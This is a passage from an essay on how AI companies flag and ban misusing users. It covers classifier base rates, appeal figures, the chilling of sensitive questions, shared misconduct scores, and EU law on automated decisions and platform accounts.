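A record is also only as good as the flags in it, and even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when misconduct is rare. Suppose 1 user in 1,000 is malicious, and a classifier catches 95% of malicious users and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The chance that a flagged user is malicious is

(0.001 × 0.95) / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.087,

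or about 9%. Out of 100,000 users, the classifier flags 95 of the 100 malicious ones and 999 honest ones. Making half of the flagged users malicious would require it to flag honest people about a tenth as often.

Waiting for a second flag works very well if honest users set off the classifier by chance, because only about ten of the 999 would do it again. But the novelist and the security tester set it off because of what they do. Suppose that all the false alarms come from 2% of honest users, whose conversations trigger the classifier half the time. The first round would still flag 999 honest users, but the second would flag about 500 of them again, which makes it far less useful.

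| | Malicious users | Honest users | Share who are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| Flagged once | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| Flagged twice, if false alarms are random | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Flagged twice, if they come from the same 2% | 90 | 500 | 15% |

If an operator assumes the third row applies when the fourth does, it will close five or six honest accounts for every malicious one. If the classifier also misreads a particular dialect, its speakers will be among those 500.

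Human reviewers can help because they make different mistakes from the classifier. If they recognise 90% of the malicious users flagged in the first round and clear 95% of the honest ones, about 86 malicious and 50 honest users remain flagged, so 63% of those still flagged are malicious. This requires the reviewers to read the conversations of 999 honest users.

The operator's response to a flag therefore matters as much as the flag's accuracy. Delaying 999 honest users by a few seconds may be justified if it also slows down 95 malicious ones, but closing the honest users' accounts would not be. OpenAI tells users that a notice about extra checks doesn't in itself mean they have broken its rules, which is the right way to treat a flag when most flagged users are honest.

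Error rates are hard to find. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months. Users filed 398,000 appeals, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, about 11% of the appeals but only 0.4% of the bans. The error rate would be roughly 0.4% if everyone who didn't appeal had deserved the ban, or 11% (about 1.2 million accounts) if those who appealed were typical of all banned users.

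The truth probably lies between these, since people with a good case have more reason to appeal, but some will have given up or opened another account. Anthropic also bans accounts for reasons other than misuse, such as opening one from an unsupported country, and doesn't say how many bans had each cause. It could estimate its error rate far better by having people review a random sample of bans, including uncontested ones.

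### Questions that users stop asking

Users who know about the record may avoid questions that could be misunderstood. A woman planning to leave a violent husband might want to ask how to turn off location tracking, withdraw cash without his noticing and rent a flat under another name. A fugitive might ask the same questions. She may lose little if she can ask a friend instead, but if she has nobody else to ask, she goes without help she needs because of the record. The operator won't see this loss in its data, because she never sent the message.

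OpenAI says that discussing a sensitive topic does not in itself lead to permanent closure of an account. That may reassure some users, but others will worry about a temporary suspension or an interrupted conversation. An operator could reassure users more by listing the subjects on which it counts requests against an account. It would leave out subjects such as health and domestic violence, and requests about them would not count unless the user threatened someone. Malicious users would learn something from the list, but much less than from a description of how the classifier works.

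People also tell chatbots things they would not tell a driver. A man might admit to violent thoughts because he wants help controlling them. If the operator does nothing and he acts on them, the victims' relatives may sue. If it reports him to the police and he was never going to act, it has revealed what he said in confidence and discouraged others from speaking openly. Jung describes the same dilemma under Korean law, where a company may face a negligence claim if it stays silent and a privacy claim if it reports the user.

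Companies that shared scores could spot a fraudster who moves from one company to the next, but they would also share mistakes. If five companies each wrongly barred 1% of honest users, and did so independently, almost no honest user would be barred by all five. If they used a single shared list with the same error rate, all five would bar the same 1%. In practice, companies' errors overlap, but without a shared list, a person misjudged by one company can still try another.

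Sharing also makes mistakes harder to correct. Some US states now require app stores to check users' ages and pass the results to app developers, and Claude's mobile app turns away anyone the store identifies as a minor. If the store is wrong, Anthropic can't change the store's record, so the user must ask the store to fix it. A mistaken misconduct score would be harder to correct than a mistaken age, because no document like a passport can prove that a user meant no harm. Companies that exchange reports should at least include the reason for each report, its date and the name of whoever made it, so that users know what to dispute and with whom.

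### European law on scoring people

The European Union's AI Act bans some kinds of social scoring, by companies as well as governments. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It concerns AI systems that evaluate or classify people over time, based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. It applies only if the resulting score leads to bad treatment that is unjustified, out of proportion to what the person did, or in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from.

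A bank that refused a loan because the applicant had been rude to a shopping agent would probably break the first rule. An operator that limited a user's access after he tried several times to defraud its customers would probably break neither rule. If it barred someone for life for swearing at an agent a few times, it might break the second rule, even if it used the score only within its own service. An average of star ratings from human drivers doesn't normally involve AI, so the ban would not apply to it. The ban might apply to the same ratings from an AI agent, which makes this one of the few places where the law treats ratings between people and AI agents differently from ratings between people.

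The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, is broader. A person can generally ask a company for the data it holds about him, which can include a score. Hiding low scores, as Lyft does, may therefore prevent disputes only until a user asks for his. Article 22 also restricts decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A company can make such decisions only if a contract with the person requires them, a law authorises them, or he has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, he can put his side, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to let companies rely on the contract exception even when a human could have made the decision.

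Drivers have used this law successfully. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's decisions to remove several drivers for alleged fraud were in effect automated, because the staff involved had contributed little. An AI company that sends flagged accounts to human reviewers can avoid Article 22 only if the reviewers actually make the decisions.

Article 22 can also apply to a company that only supplies the score. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency was making an automated decision when lenders relied heavily on the scores it sold them. The same reasoning could apply to a firm that sold ratings of AI users. In February 2025 the court ruled that a person is entitled to an understandable explanation of how the company used their data to reach the result, and that handing over a formula isn't enough.

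The Platform Work Directive gives workers the most specific rights. It covers people who work through platforms such as Uber, including the self-employed. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, and the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can ask for a review and must get a proper written answer within two weeks. The directive took effect in December 2024, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law, so what workers can claim today depends on whether their country met the deadline.

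None of this applies to customers. A person who took jobs from an AI agent through such a platform could have these rights against the platform, but a user who sends an agent to do their work would not.

### A user whom an AI turns away

A user's rights depend mostly on what he has lost. If Claude declines a request, he has no formal appeal and hardly needs one, because he can rephrase it or ask elsewhere. If Claude ends the chat, he can open another. These losses are small compared with a driver's, and a right to human review of every refusal would require a huge number of reviewers.

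Users can, by contrast, appeal a ban. Anthropic lets banned users log in to fill out an appeal form, delete their accounts and export at least some of their data. OpenAI sends an appeal link with the notice of a suspension or closure and warns that a review may not restore the account. These procedures resemble the ones Uber offers drivers, but Anthropic and OpenAI set most of the terms themselves, and neither promises an answer by a fixed date.

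European law fills part of the gap. Under the Digital Services Act, a company that hosts users' content must give reasons when it suspends an account over that content. An online platform must also let the user complain for free for at least six months after the decision, and it may not use software alone to decide the complaint. However, these duties depend on the type of service, and Anthropic regards only some features of Claude.ai as within the Act's scope. For the rest, a banned user has to rely on his contract and on Article 22, under which he must show that losing the account affected him significantly. A freelancer who did all his work with an agent has a better case than someone who used it to plan holidays. In the United States, a company can generally refuse a customer for any reason that discrimination or consumer law doesn't forbid.

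Users arguably need less protection than drivers, since most can switch to another AI within minutes and keep their income. This argument weakens as more people depend on one agent that stores their files and details of their work, and it fails if companies share scores. An operator could match its procedures to what the user stands to lose: a short reason for a refusal, an end date for extra checks, and written reasons and a human reviewer for a ban. An operator worried that detailed reasons would help fraudsters evade detection can still tell a user that it banned him for requesting forged invoices on 3 May, without revealing how it noticed. An innocent user could then explain that he was training accountants to recognise them.

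An operator's customer may be worst off. Suppose the travel company's agent runs on an OpenAI model, and a traveller's questions about airport security look to OpenAI like a serious violation. OpenAI can block the code that represents him. He has no OpenAI account through which to appeal, and may not know that OpenAI was involved. The travel company could ask OpenAI to unblock him, but OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock an individual code. The company could give him a new one, but OpenAI asks operators to stop blocked users from returning under new accounts.
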